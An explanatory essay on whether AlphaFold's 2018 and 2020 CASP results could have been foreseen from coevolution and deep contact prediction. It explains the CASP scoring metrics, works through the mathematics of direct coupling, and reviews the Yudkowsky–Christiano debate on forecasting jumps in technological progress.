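# Whether AlphaFold's jump was foreseeable from coevolution and deep contact prediction

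## What CASP measures, and which jumps are in question

AlphaFold refers to two computer systems, built by the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The first AlphaFold won the 2018 round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. AlphaFold 2, a redesigned system, won the 2020 round by a far larger margin. Before both wins, in the 2014 and 2016 rounds (CASP11 and CASP12), researchers had become much better at the narrower task of predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, first through statistics on related sequences from many organisms and then through deep neural networks. How much of DeepMind's success an attentive observer could have predicted from those earlier results depends on what CASP measures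 and on what the observer could have known at each moment.

### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In his 1972 Nobel speech, Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure (DeepMind, *AlphaFold*, 2020). If so, a computer could in principle predict structures from sequences, replacing laboratory work that can take years for a single structure. The incentive is large because known sequences far outnumber experimental structures. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2016) counted 106,000 experimental structures at the end of 2015, against 55 million known sequences. A computer can't feasibly try every possible shape, since Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical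 protein has about 10^300 of them.

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep similar shapes, so a modeller who finds a relative with a known structure can use it as a template, copying the backbone and adjusting it where the sequences differ. For decades this method produced the most accurate models. A free-modelling target is a protein, or a domain (a compact section of one), for which no known structure can serve as a template. These targets are harder because the modeller has to work out the whole fold. The category's boundary is imprecise, because "no template" in practice means none that a sequence search can detect. The database may still contain a similar fold, and some groups have found one by checking which known structures fit their predicted contacts.

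### The blind test

CASP depends on laboratories that have just solved a structure, or are about to, and agree to share the sequence before they publish. The organisers pass the sequences to the modelling groups. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2016 procedure. Automated servers had three days to return a model, and other groups had up to three weeks. Each group could submit five models per target and had to name the one it trusted most. Independent assessors compared the models with the experimental structures and learned who had made them only after reporting their conclusions. That year 96 research groups took part, and the assessors scored 71 targets.

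The blinding matters to a forecaster because it stops developers from tuning a method to the test answers, which they can do without meaning to when they test on structures already in the database. But the record is thin, with one data point every two years, each based on only a few dozen free-modelling targets, so a handful of odd proteins can move an average. Changes in target difficulty can also look like progress, though *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the 2018 round, found only very small differences in the average difficulty of free-modelling targets across CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13.

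### Alignments, contacts and scores

Most of these methods start from a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up related protein sequences from many organisms position by position. When two positions tend to mutate together across the family, a pattern called coevolution, the two residues may touch in the folded protein. Detecting this pattern requires many sequences, and near-copies add little, so alignment depth counts only sequences that are sufficiently different. For CASP12, the organisers counted only sequences less than 90% identical that covered at least 60% of the target. Dividing this count by the protein's length makes proteins comparable. For example, 300 such sequences for a protein of 150 residues give a depth of 2.

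Two residues are in contact if their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. For a protein of L residues, a contact map is an L by L grid with a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. A correct and reasonably complete map strongly constrains the protein's fold.

CASP's usual measure of contact prediction is L/5 precision, where L is the number of residues in the protein. Assessors take a method's L/5 most confident long-range contacts and compute the share that are right. Long-range contacts are between residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain. Closer pairs are excluded because they often touch whatever the overall fold. For a protein of 150 residues, the measure covers 30 predictions, so a method that gets 21 right scores 70%. Because these predictions cover only a small part of the contact map,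 a method can score 100% while its predicted structure is still rough.

For whole structures the main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of residues whose alpha carbon, a backbone atom, falls within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position. GDT_TS is the average of the four:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

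A model with 40% of its residues inside the tightest limit, then 55%, 70% and 95%, scores 65.

A random model scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the topology is usually correct, meaning that the helices and strands are arranged and connected in the right way. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed at CASP13, puts accurate topology at around 70 and correct fine detail, including side chains, above 90 in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the experimental structures also contain errors. The same 20-point rise therefore means finding the fold when it is from 30 to 50, but placing most of the backbone to within an ångström or two when it is from 70 to 90.

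### The plateau before CASP11

For roughly ten years before 2014, the headline scores barely changed. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, called it a period of "almost absolute stagnation". In their overview of CASP11, the organisers, Moult and colleagues, described free modelling as "largely stuck for the last decade" until that round, and contact prediction as emerging from "20 years in the doldrums". Typically, more than 80% of predicted contacts had been wrong.

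Besides looking at the raw scores, the organisers took a server, SAM-T08, whose method had not changed since 2008, gave it the databases available at each round, and compared its models with the best submitted. The comparison suggested no substantial progress in overall accuracy from CASP8 to CASP11. They then ran a second server on the CASP11 targets twice, once with current databases and once with those from six years earlier. Many models improved with the newer data, a few by 60 GDT_TS points. Biologists were therefore getting better models every year, but largely because experimenters kept adding templates, which does little for a protein that has no template.

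During the plateau, methods that assemble a protein from short fragments of known structures did improve on small targets, under 100 residues, but they did not appear to scale to larger ones. At CASP10, in 2012, no free-modelling target longer than 100 residues had a model above 50 GDT_TS. In the overview of that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2014) still claimed steady progress in overall accuracy, after allowing for the more irregular proteins laboratories were now supplying, and pointed to better modelling of regions that templates leave uncovered. This is a fair qualification for template-based work, but it changes little for free-modelling targets of ordinary size.

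CASP results could also lag behind new methods. *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10* (Monastyrskyy, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2014) reports that the newest coevolution methods did not take part in 2012, probably because none of the 114 targets had a deep enough alignment. Anyone following only the CASP scores would have seen no improvement, although the methods that ended the plateau were already available.

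### The two jumps

The first AlphaFold was one of 98 entrants at CASP13 in 2018. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's paper on the system, reports high-accuracy structures for 24 of 43 domains that were free-modelling targets or on the border of that category. The next best method managed 14. High accuracy here means at least 0.7 on the TM score, another measure of backbone similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. The assessors ranked groups by summed z-scores, which measure how far a group scored above the average entrant on each target. In free modelling, AlphaFold totalled 52.8 and the runner-up 36.6.

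Several groups contributed to the rise in the organisers' trend line for the best models, which stayed above 60 GDT_TS even for the most difficult targets. AlQuraishi put AlphaFold's advance at about 1.8 times the average gain per round since CASP10, and the runner-up's at almost exactly the average. He told readers to take the comparison with "a mountainful of salt" because it relies on very few rounds. By his estimate, AlphaFold's win was unusually large, but the field made about half of the advance without DeepMind.

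At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on free-modelling targets. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that 87 of 92 domains scored above 70 and 58 above 90, and that the summed z-score was 244.0, against 90.8 for the next group. The summed z-score covers both easy and hard targets, so it is not directly comparable with the free-modelling figure from 2018. AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold was the best method on about a third of the targets in 2018. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found that other groups scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. They judged about two thirds of the best models competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy, and concluded that the problem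 was solved for single, ordered proteins.

There are good reasons to ask about the two systems separately. Jumper and colleagues call the 2020 system "entirely different" from its predecessor. Best contact precision, which had risen before the first jump, did not improve between CASP13 and CASP14, perhaps because developers had turned to predicting distances. Even if contact prediction foreshadowed the 2018 result, that may therefore be weak evidence that it foreshadowed the 2020 result.

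### Four questions and three forecast dates

"Foreseeable" can mean several things, and a forecaster may be right about one and badly wrong about another.

- **Direction.** Would accuracy on free-modelling targets keep rising, and would deep learning on evolutionary data drive the rise?
- **Size.** Would the best models get the fold right, at 50 or 60 GDT_TS, or come close to experiment, at 90?
- **Date.** In which round would a given level arrive? Someone could expect experimental accuracy with confidence and still place it ten years too late.
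- **Who.** Would the advance come from one of the academic groups that had led CASP for years, or from a newcomer?

CASP scores are mostly evidence about the direction and size of the jumps. An observer could learn very little from them about who would win in 2018, because DeepMind had not entered any earlier round.

The answers also depend on the forecast date, and the earliest useful one is the end of CASP11, in late 2014. By then the new coevolution methods had produced accurate models for two free-modelling targets, one of them a protein of 256 residues, well beyond any earlier CASP result for proteins without templates. The methods were also known to need a deep, high-quality alignment, which few targets had. In an overview published only in 2016, Moult and colleagues expected rapid sequencing to bring many more proteins within range and wrote that it "has the potential to transform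 the field". A forecaster in 2014 therefore had the results but not this interpretation of them.

Much more was known after CASP12 and the papers of 2017. L/5 precision had risen from 27% to 47% in one round. Half of the 32 free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues had a model above 50 GDT_TS, whereas CASP11 had produced four such models in total. Moult and colleagues called this the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance improving models. Jinbo Xu's group had also published a contact predictor that used a deep residual network, a neural network whose shortcut connections make it possible to train many layers. DeepMind had apparently already started work, since it said in November 2020 that AlphaFold had taken four years.

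After CASP13 ended in December 2018, only AlphaFold 2 remained to be forecast. The first AlphaFold's scores and the outline of its method were now public. A few weeks before the results came out, Xu had posted a preprint on predicting distances between residues instead of yes-or-no contacts, an idea DeepMind had also used. DeepMind gave two talks at the meeting, which by AlQuraishi's account were detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. It did not release its code then, and its full paper appeared in January 2020, too late for a forecast made at the end of CASP13 but in time to revise one before the next round.

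## Three answers, and the points on which they part

One answer is that the decisive ingredients of AlphaFold were public by 2017, so anyone following the field closely should have expected its success. The opposite answer is that AlphaFold 2 broke the trend, and that earlier work looks like its forerunner only in hindsight. A third is that the direction of progress was foreseeable, and perhaps the first AlphaFold was too, but AlphaFold 2's accuracy and timing were not. People don't divide neatly among these answers, and AlQuraishi's writing contains evidence for all three.

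### The ingredients were public by 2017

The case that AlphaFold's jump was foreseeable rests on evidence that was public by the end of 2017. Sequence databases were growing fast, statistical methods could extract contacts from deep alignments, and a deep residual network had made the predicted contacts much more accurate. CASP12 had shown that better contacts produced better models on blind targets.

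Jinbo Xu's group has a good claim to priority. It had published its residual network for predicting contacts before DeepMind entered any round of CASP. Its preprint on predicting distances came out before the CASP13 results, so the group can't have taken the idea from AlphaFold's win. Xu's group and DeepMind both turned to distances at about the same time, so that step was probably foreseeable from what the field already knew.

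AlQuraishi's comparison with ImageNet strengthens the case. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision groups used for a yearly competition. In 2012 a deep neural network won with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to deep learning. Within three years the best networks had error rates below 5%. After CASP14 some people called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein science, but AlQuraishi disagreed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. He uses the term for the first time deep learning beats the conventional methods and makes a field take notice. He wrote that the closest structure prediction had come to this was a 2016 paper by Xu, the first to show a real effect of deep learning on the problem.

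If AlQuraishi is right, a forecaster at the end of 2017 had a useful precedent. Image recognition kept improving for years after 2012, so deep learning on proteins probably had several good rounds ahead of it. The first AlphaFold fits that expectation, but AlphaFold 2 fits it much less well. AlQuraishi likened AlphaFold 2 to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012, and called the original ImageNet result incremental by comparison. The precedent therefore supports a forecast of fast improvement over several rounds, but not of near-experimental accuracy by 2020. He also drew the comparison in December 2020, when he knew the outcome, whereas a forecaster in 2017 would have had to recognise the moment without that knowledge.

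### AlphaFold 2 broke the trend

AlQuraishi also provides strong evidence for the opposite answer. He built structure predictors and knew the contact work well, yet in 2018 he did not expect this level of accuracy before the late 2020s. Shortly before CASP14 he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, and even then he guessed a median GDT_TS of about 80, when the actual figure was 92.4. He wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

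He explains the error by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, however hard, specialists know what has to be done and can estimate the effort. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach the solution, which may take a year or a century. In his view, structure prediction was a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2, and it turned out to be easier than specialists had thought. He might even have said beforehand that the last stretch would need physics-based simulation of moving atoms. On this account, the information needed to date the advance did not exist until somebody had made it. That is a good reason for a wide forecast, but someone who thought the answer might take anywhere from one year to a hundred should have given an early date some probability, and so been surprised by 2020 but not astonished.

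Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the search for precursors itself. His argument comes from a dispute about how abruptly very powerful AI might arrive. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that slightly weaker systems would come first and would already have large effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, and Yudkowsky used AlphaFold 2 as an example more than once.

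He claims that after any advance, however sudden, someone can find earlier systems that seem to foreshadow it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached criticality, for example, it was almost critical. But an earlier system can have most of a later one's parts without coming close to its performance. By his account AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added little to existing AI methods, yet it still broke the trend in computer Go. Usefulness also doesn't always rise in step with performance. He says the first AlphaFold "presaged" AlphaFold 2, but only the later system was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a structure. He supposes that one could find precedents for AlphaFold 2's components scattered around the AI field, and thinks that only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

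The logic is easy to put in terms of probability. Suppose G is the hypothesis that progress was gradual and J the hypothesis that it came in a jump. Finding a precursor should change the odds between them by the factor

P(precursor found | G) / P(precursor found | J)

If a determined historian will find a precursor in either case, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the factor. Finding one then provides almost no evidence, however impressive the precursor looks.

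This argument is persuasive against a list of earlier ideas but weaker against earlier scores, because gradual progress and a jump would produce different scores. CASP had measured performance on a common scale for years, and scores on free-modelling targets had clearly begun to rise before DeepMind entered. The first AlphaFold therefore had precursors in results as well as in components. For AlphaFold 2, the scores support Yudkowsky's view, since no other group at CASP14 came close to it.

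Yudkowsky's own view did not single out proteins in advance either. In a second conversation that September, he, Christiano and Cotra discussed what each would have bet on in the past. Yudkowsky conceded that in 2015 he could not have said that Go would break above its trend. He could only have bet that some trends in a collection would break. A forecaster who thought this way in 2017 would have been less surprised by AlphaFold 2 but would have had no particular reason to expect it.

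### The direction, but not the size or the date

AlQuraishi's stated opinions come closest to the middle answer. He judged the first AlphaFold impressive but within the usual expectations of academic progress, at an accelerated rate. He did not foresee the second system.

Christiano's general view that progress is mostly continuous gives this answer a theoretical basis. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he offers two reasons for it. First, making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, so a single small idea rarely has a big effect. Second, more people are already working where the returns are larger, so they are less likely to have all missed an easy improvement. He regards the first as a strong regularity and the second as a slightly weaker one.

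Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, summarises Christiano's view in a separate conversation with him and Yudkowsky. On her reading, he expects smooth progress in numbers that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in numbers that hardly anyone works on, such as the height reached by early aircraft. Christiano himself says that big jumps appear in areas where few people work. He also thinks that extending a trend has worked far better than other kinds of forecasting, though its reliability depends on how far ahead one looks.

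When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaFold 2 in their first conversation, Christiano did not apply this reasoning to it. He replied that he had "no idea" what it was good for or how large the community working on it was, and guessed that its value was pretty small. His reply was about economic value, not about whether biologists or forecasters should have seen the system coming.

It is also unclear what Christiano's view implies here. By 2018 CASP had run for 24 years and drew nearly a hundred groups, all trying to raise much the same scores. His view seems to predict smooth progress on such a measure, in which case AlphaFold 2 counts against it. But the groups were mostly academic, and Christiano had explained the jump in Go as the result of a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He also allowed that a new competitor improving faster can win by a very large margin, though he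 was betting that newcomers would usually appear while still slightly worse than their predecessors. DeepMind was somewhat ahead of everyone when it arrived in 2018 and far ahead two years later. Whether that contradicts his view depends on how much money and effort had already gone into structure prediction, which Christiano said he didn't know.

A forecaster with no settled theory might begin with a base rate. In a hypothetical example from Rohin Shah, another participant in the discussions, 1 technology in 20 has shown a certain kind of jump, so the forecaster starts at 5% for the next one and then adjusts for whatever is special about it. Rob Bensinger objects that the general rate soon stops mattering once you know what you are dealing with. Most shops don't sell books, but that is irrelevant if you know you are in a bookshop. For proteins, the two positions lead to much the same advice.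 After CASP12 there was specific evidence of acceleration, and after CASP13 there was also a well-funded entrant that had just won at its first attempt, so a forecaster taking either position had good reason to go above 5%.

### Telling a precursor from a hindsight one

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how orderly technological progress is, but they agree that a claim to have seen something coming needs a prediction made beforehand. Yudkowsky complains that somebody can always draw a straight line once they know which graph to draw. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky keeps counting events as victories without having said what he expected. Both complaints imply that a real precursor is one from which somebody could have named a measure, a number and a date in advance.

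Their argument about Go shows why it is useful to fix a measure beforehand, since such a measure can reveal a large surprise as easily as a small one. Christiano described computer Go as having improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year since 1980. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked this unit afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano had a good answer, which was that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But the trend did not make AlphaGo's successors predictable. Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's later Go system came about ten years earlier than the trend implied.

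Even when a forecast gives numbers and dates, careful readers can disagree about what it predicted. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the trend in computing power, and did it well. He concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that an ordinary $1,000 computer would be by 2030. Yudkowsky remembers this as a forecast of human-level AI around 2010, and therefore as a failure, while Christiano reads the same book as pointing to about 2030.

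Yudkowsky does accept one kind of trend forecast, in which a quantity has followed a steady graph, we know what a certain level on the graph corresponds to, and that level is not far off compared with the length of the graph so far. As of CASP12, contact precision had been low for about twenty years and then risen by 20 percentage points in a single round, which is far from steady. It was also uncertain how precise the contacts had to be before a program could build an accurate structure from them.

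The size of a surprise also depends on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In computer chess, for example, it counts a 2007 jump as a bit over five years of progress. AlQuraishi estimated the first AlphaFold's gain at 1.8 times the average per round since CASP10, or about 3.6 years of progress in two years. Compared with the flat decade before CASP11, almost any gain would equal decades of progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement to extend past progress, and here that judgement can decide the answer. A forecaster should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the result.

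Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually produced one forecast that meets the test. In the comments under their first conversation, they estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano settled on about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is modest evidence, favouring Yudkowsky's estimate by a factor of two or more, but neither man can reinterpret it later.

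By this standard, L/5 precision was a usable measure before AlphaFold, since CASP's organisers had defined it and published it for several rounds. Their remark that coevolution had the potential to transform the field is weaker because it came without a number or a date, and the ImageNet comparison fails because AlQuraishi made it afterwards. Stricter rules may still not bring agreement, because AlphaFold is at most two events. The essay *continuity assumptions* suggests that researchers have deep intuitions about whether change is smooth or abrupt, and that clever people can usually reinterpret a single event to fit them.

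### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about whether contact precision was a usable leading indicator. It was measured in blind tests, had a fixed definition, and rose before the accuracy of whole structures did. But the rise was recent, and a forecaster had to guess whether it would continue. It stopped after CASP13, so contact precision may have been useful for forecasting the 2018 results but not the 2020 ones.

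Even someone who foresaw the progress in contact prediction perfectly would also have had to foresee a way to get from contacts to accurate structures, because knowing that two residues touch does not place either of them to within an ångström. Those who think AlphaFold was foreseeable have to hold that better contacts, or a natural extension such as distances, would bring models most of the way to experimental accuracy. Their opponents can accept that contacts reveal the fold and still argue that fine detail was a separate problem, as AlQuraishi did when he thought it might require physics.

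AlphaFold 2 raises a different difficulty, because some of the ideas behind it had already been published but did not look promising. The system learned directly from the aligned sequences instead of from summary statistics, and AlQuraishi notes that simpler versions of this approach existed in the literature. DeepMind also trained the whole process, from alignment to finished structure, as one system. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had already built models trained this way, but they used little or no evolutionary information, and neither model could compete with methods that relied on alignments. A forecaster who read these papers would have known the ideas but seen them score poorly. Yudkowsky describes this situation, in which the parts exist but their performance does not suggest that a jump is coming.

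The last disagreement is about whether the forecaster had to foresee an outside entrant. AlQuraishi observed that the runner-up at CASP14 had made roughly the progress he expected of the whole field. If so, his forecast was reasonable for the academic groups, and most of his error came from DeepMind. On Christiano's reasoning, the difference would have come from resources, which an observer could have watched for, since a company that had spent heavily on Go might well look for another famous problem. Yudkowsky attributes it to a rare skill at combining methods, which is much harder to see from outside. Either way, DeepMind had entered and won by December 2018, so after that a forecaster had only to predict how fast it would improve.

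## What coevolution had shown by CASP11

Whether contact precision was a useful leading indicator depends partly on why it rose. It first rose because researchers corrected an error in the statistics they had applied to alignments since the 1990s.

### Correlated columns

Residues that touch limit each other's mutations. In an example from Moult and colleagues, a positively charged side chain fits beside a negative one but not beside another positive one. Size also matters, since two large side chains may clash and two small ones may leave a hole. When one residue mutates, surviving descendants often carry a compensating change in the other, so the two residues' columns in the sequence alignment vary together.

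Here is an invented alignment of eight sequences, cut down to three positions. K (lysine) is positively charged, E (glutamate) is negatively charged, and L (leucine) and V (valine) have no charge.

| Sequence | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | E | L |
| 2 | K | E | V |
| 3 | K | E | L |
| 4 | K | E | V |
| 5 | E | K | L |
| 6 | E | K | V |
| 7 | E | K | L |
| 8 | E | K | V |

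Mutual information measures how much the letter in one column reduces our uncertainty about the letter in another:

MI(i, j) = Σ fᵢⱼ(a, b) × log₂[ fᵢⱼ(a, b) / (fᵢ(a) × fⱼ(b)) ]

Here fᵢ(a) is the share of sequences with letter a at position i, fᵢⱼ(a, b) is the share with a at i and b at j, and the sum runs over all combinations of letters. At positions 12 and 47, half the sequences have K and E. If the columns were independent, only a quarter would (½ × ½). This combination contributes ½ × log₂(½ / ¼), or half a bit. The reverse combination, E and K, contributes the same, for a total of 1 bit. At positions 12 and 80, all four combinations occur in a quarter of the sequences each, as expected by chance, so the mutual information is 0. A simple contact predictor computes the mutual information for every pair of columns and ranks the pairs from highest to lowest.

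Compensating mutations are less consistent in real proteins. For example, if sequence 4 had K at position 47 and sequence 8 had E, the mutual information between positions 12 and 47 would fall from 1 bit to 0.19 bits.

### Why correlation misleads

In an invented family of 200 sequences, position B touches positions A and C, but A and C are far apart. Half the sequences have K at B and half have E. A has the opposite charge to B in 90% of sequences. C also does in 90%, independently of whether A does.

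Among the 100 sequences with E at B, 81 have K at both A and C, 9 have K only at A, 9 have K only at C, and 1 has K at neither. The 100 sequences with K at B have the same counts with K and E swapped. A and C therefore have the same charge in 164 of the 200 sequences, although they are not in contact. The mutual information is 0.53 bits for each real contact, A with B and B with C, and 0.32 bits for the false contact between A and C. A real but looser contact, like the one at 0.19 bits above, would rank below the false one.

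The correlation between A and C disappears once B is fixed. Among the sequences with E at B, C is K in 81 of the 90 where A is K, and in 9 of the 10 where A is E. Both are 90%, so A adds no information about C. Each residue in a folded protein touches several others, so such chains occur throughout it. Moult and colleagues call the failure to allow for these chains a basic theoretical error and a major cause of the false contacts that had discredited the method.

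### Potts models and direct coupling

The remedy is to fit one model to all the columns at once, so that the links from A to B and from B to C can account for the correlation between A and C. The usual choice is a Potts model, which comes from the physics of interacting particles. It gives every possible sequence a probability:

P(a₁, a₂, …) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i. The first sum runs over all positions and the second over all pairs of positions. The field hᵢ(a) is the preference for amino acid a at position i, regardless of the other positions. The coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) raises or lowers the probability of finding a at i together with b at j. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

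In the invented family, K and E are equally common at every position, so the fields are zero. The data can be reproduced with a coupling of +1.10 for opposite charges and −1.10 for like charges, both between A and B and between B and C, and zero coupling between A and C. Because exp(1.10) is about 3, each opposite pair multiplies a sequence's weight by 3 and each like pair divides it by 3. With residues listed in the order A, B, C, KEK has a weight of 9, KEE and EEK have 1 each, and EEE has 1/9, which matches their proportions of 81, 9, 9 and 1 in the alignment.

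Nobody can compute Z directly for a real protein, because it is a sum over all possible sequences. With 20 amino acids and a gap symbol, a chain of 150 positions has about 10^198 possible sequences. Practical methods use approximations that avoid the sum.

One approach inverts a covariance matrix. If K counts as +1 and E as −1, the covariances in the example are −0.8 for A and B, −0.8 for B and C, and 0.64 for A and C. In the inverse, the same entries are 2.22, 2.22 and 0. The false pair, A and C, vanishes because each entry of the inverse reflects the correlation that remains between two positions when all the others stay fixed. A real alignment needs a separate variable for each amino acid at each position, so 150 residues produce a matrix with about 3,000 rows, and with too few sequences it has no usable inverse. The PSICOV program handles this with a penalty that pushes most entries of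 the inverse to zero, which is reasonable because most residue pairs don't touch.

The other main approach, pseudolikelihood, replaces the probability of a whole sequence with the probability of each letter given all the rest:

P(aᵢ | the rest) = exp[ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ] / (the same expression summed over all letters at i)

The denominator now has only 21 terms. When position B holds E, the formula gives K at position A a probability of 3 / (3 + ⅓), or 0.9, which matches the alignment. The program adjusts the fields and couplings until these probabilities fit every position of every sequence as well as possible. A protein of 150 residues has 11,175 pairs of positions, and so nearly 5 million couplings. These methods therefore need deep alignments and some penalty on large values.

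To get a contact list, the program reduces each pair's table of couplings to one number, usually the square root of the sum of the squared couplings. That gives 2.2 for A and B and 0 for A and C. It then usually subtracts a background score to correct for positions that appear coupled to everything, often because the sequences share ancestors. It sorts the pairs by score and drops those close together in the chain. Even a strong direct coupling can be misleading, because the two residues may touch only between two copies of the protein or interact only through a small molecule bound to it.

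### From 1994 to GREMLIN

Researchers first tried to predict contacts from correlated mutations in about 1994, and CASP added a contact category in 1996. Progress was poor, and *Contact prediction in protein modeling* (2008) reports that many developers abandoned their methods after CASP6 in 2004, probably because people building structures made little use of the predictions.

In 2009 Martin Weigt and colleagues applied direct coupling analysis, the general name for fitting such a model, to contacts between two proteins. In 2010 Lukas Burger and Erik van Nimwegen published another way to separate direct from indirect coevolution. In 2011 Faruck Morcos and colleagues showed that a fast version based on matrix inversion worked across many protein families, and Debora Marks and colleagues built three-dimensional models from such contacts with their method EVfold. David Jones's group at University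 College London followed with PSICOV in 2012. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used GREMLIN, which relies on pseudolikelihood, and found in a 2013 study that it was more accurate than the inversion methods.

*Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction methods* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2021) compared old and new programs on 610 proteins. L/5 precision averaged about 20% for the older machine-learning methods and 43% for methods that separate direct from indirect coupling. The tests used much larger sequence databases than anyone had in 2014, so a forecaster at that date should have expected a smaller gain from this correction.

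Moult and colleagues point out that statisticians and physicists already knew about the problem and had ways to treat it. This fits poorly with Christiano's view that a field's researchers are unlikely to all miss an easy improvement, although many of the people who might have found this one had left the field. It also gave forecasters some reason to think that other ideas from outside the field could bring quick gains.

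### Contact prediction at CASP11

Twenty-nine groups predicted contacts in 2014, and at least eight of them used the new coevolution methods. Monastyrskyy, D'Andrea and colleagues assessed the predictions on 40 free-modelling domains in *New encouraging developments in contact prediction* (2016). MetaPSICOV, which Jones's group entered as the server CONSIP2, ranked first with an average L/5 precision of 27%. The runner-up, which also used coevolution, reached 21%.

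*Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) gives the best method of 2012 a score of about 21%, while the CASP11 assessors put it at 20%. The CASP12 paper also reports that only one group in 2014 did significantly better than that. The field as a whole had therefore barely improved. With 40 domains, even MetaPSICOV's lead was uncertain, and a t-test found no significant difference in precision between it and the runner-up.

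The rise from 21% to 27% understates the advance in one respect, because the targets were probably getting harder. The assessors also tracked SAM-T08, the server whose method had not changed since 2008. The best method's precision was 1.06 times SAM-T08's in 2010, 1.30 times in 2012 and 2.01 times in 2014. Those ratios imply that SAM-T08's precision fell from about 20% in 2010 to about 13% in 2014.

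MetaPSICOV used a two-stage neural network to combine three coevolution programs, PSICOV, GREMLIN and a version of direct coupling analysis, with older kinds of evidence. Kosciolek and Jones explain in *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* (2015) that the programs find partly different contacts, so combining them works better than using any one alone. In earlier tests the method had reached about 80% precision with roughly 300 sufficiently different sequences, but the median CASP11 domain had 44.

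Precision also varied widely between domains. MetaPSICOV scored above 40% on 11 domains and below 20% on half of the full set. Its most confident contact was right in only 49% of cases. It scored 7.5% on one domain with hundreds of relatives, because the server had aligned the whole protein and an easier neighbouring domain had dominated the alignment. When Kosciolek and Jones realigned that domain alone, precision rose to 62.5%. They did the same for six other poor results, with mixed success. Using this change on all seven would have raised the overall average by about 2 points.

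Monastyrskyy and colleagues write that the new methods' success surprised many people, because CASP11, like CASP10, had no targets with especially deep alignments. Some of the surprise was unwarranted, since two of MetaPSICOV's four best results on shallow alignments used known structures as templates. But people who followed the field closely had not expected the methods to work on CASP's targets so soon.

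### Target T0806

Baker's group, which had not entered the contact category, produced the most striking structure of the round, a model of T0806. This 256-residue protein comes from *E. coli*, and the best available template had a very different structure. *Improved de novo Structure Prediction in CASP11 by Incorporating Co-evolution Information* (Ovchinnikov, Kim and colleagues, 2015) describes how the group modelled it.

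The alignment had nearly five sequences per residue. GREMLIN ranked the residue pairs, and the group's standard procedure kept the top 3L/2, or 384 for a protein of this length. Rosetta, the group's modelling program, assembles a chain from short fragments of known structures while searching for low energy. The predicted contacts were added as energy terms that reward a model for bringing the paired residues together. The group chose a reward that levels off beyond a certain distance, so that a false contact doesn't pull on residues that are far apart. True contacts don't pull at that range either, so the program has to try a great many shapes. Much of this search ran on volunteers' home computers. The group then repeatedly recombined the best models, because a single run rarely gets every region right.

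The submitted model had an error of 2.9 ångströms over 223 residues and 3.6 over all 256. This error is the root-mean-square distance between matching backbone atoms after superimposing the model on the experimental structure. The model scored 60.7 on GDT_TS, and the next best group's model scored about 34.

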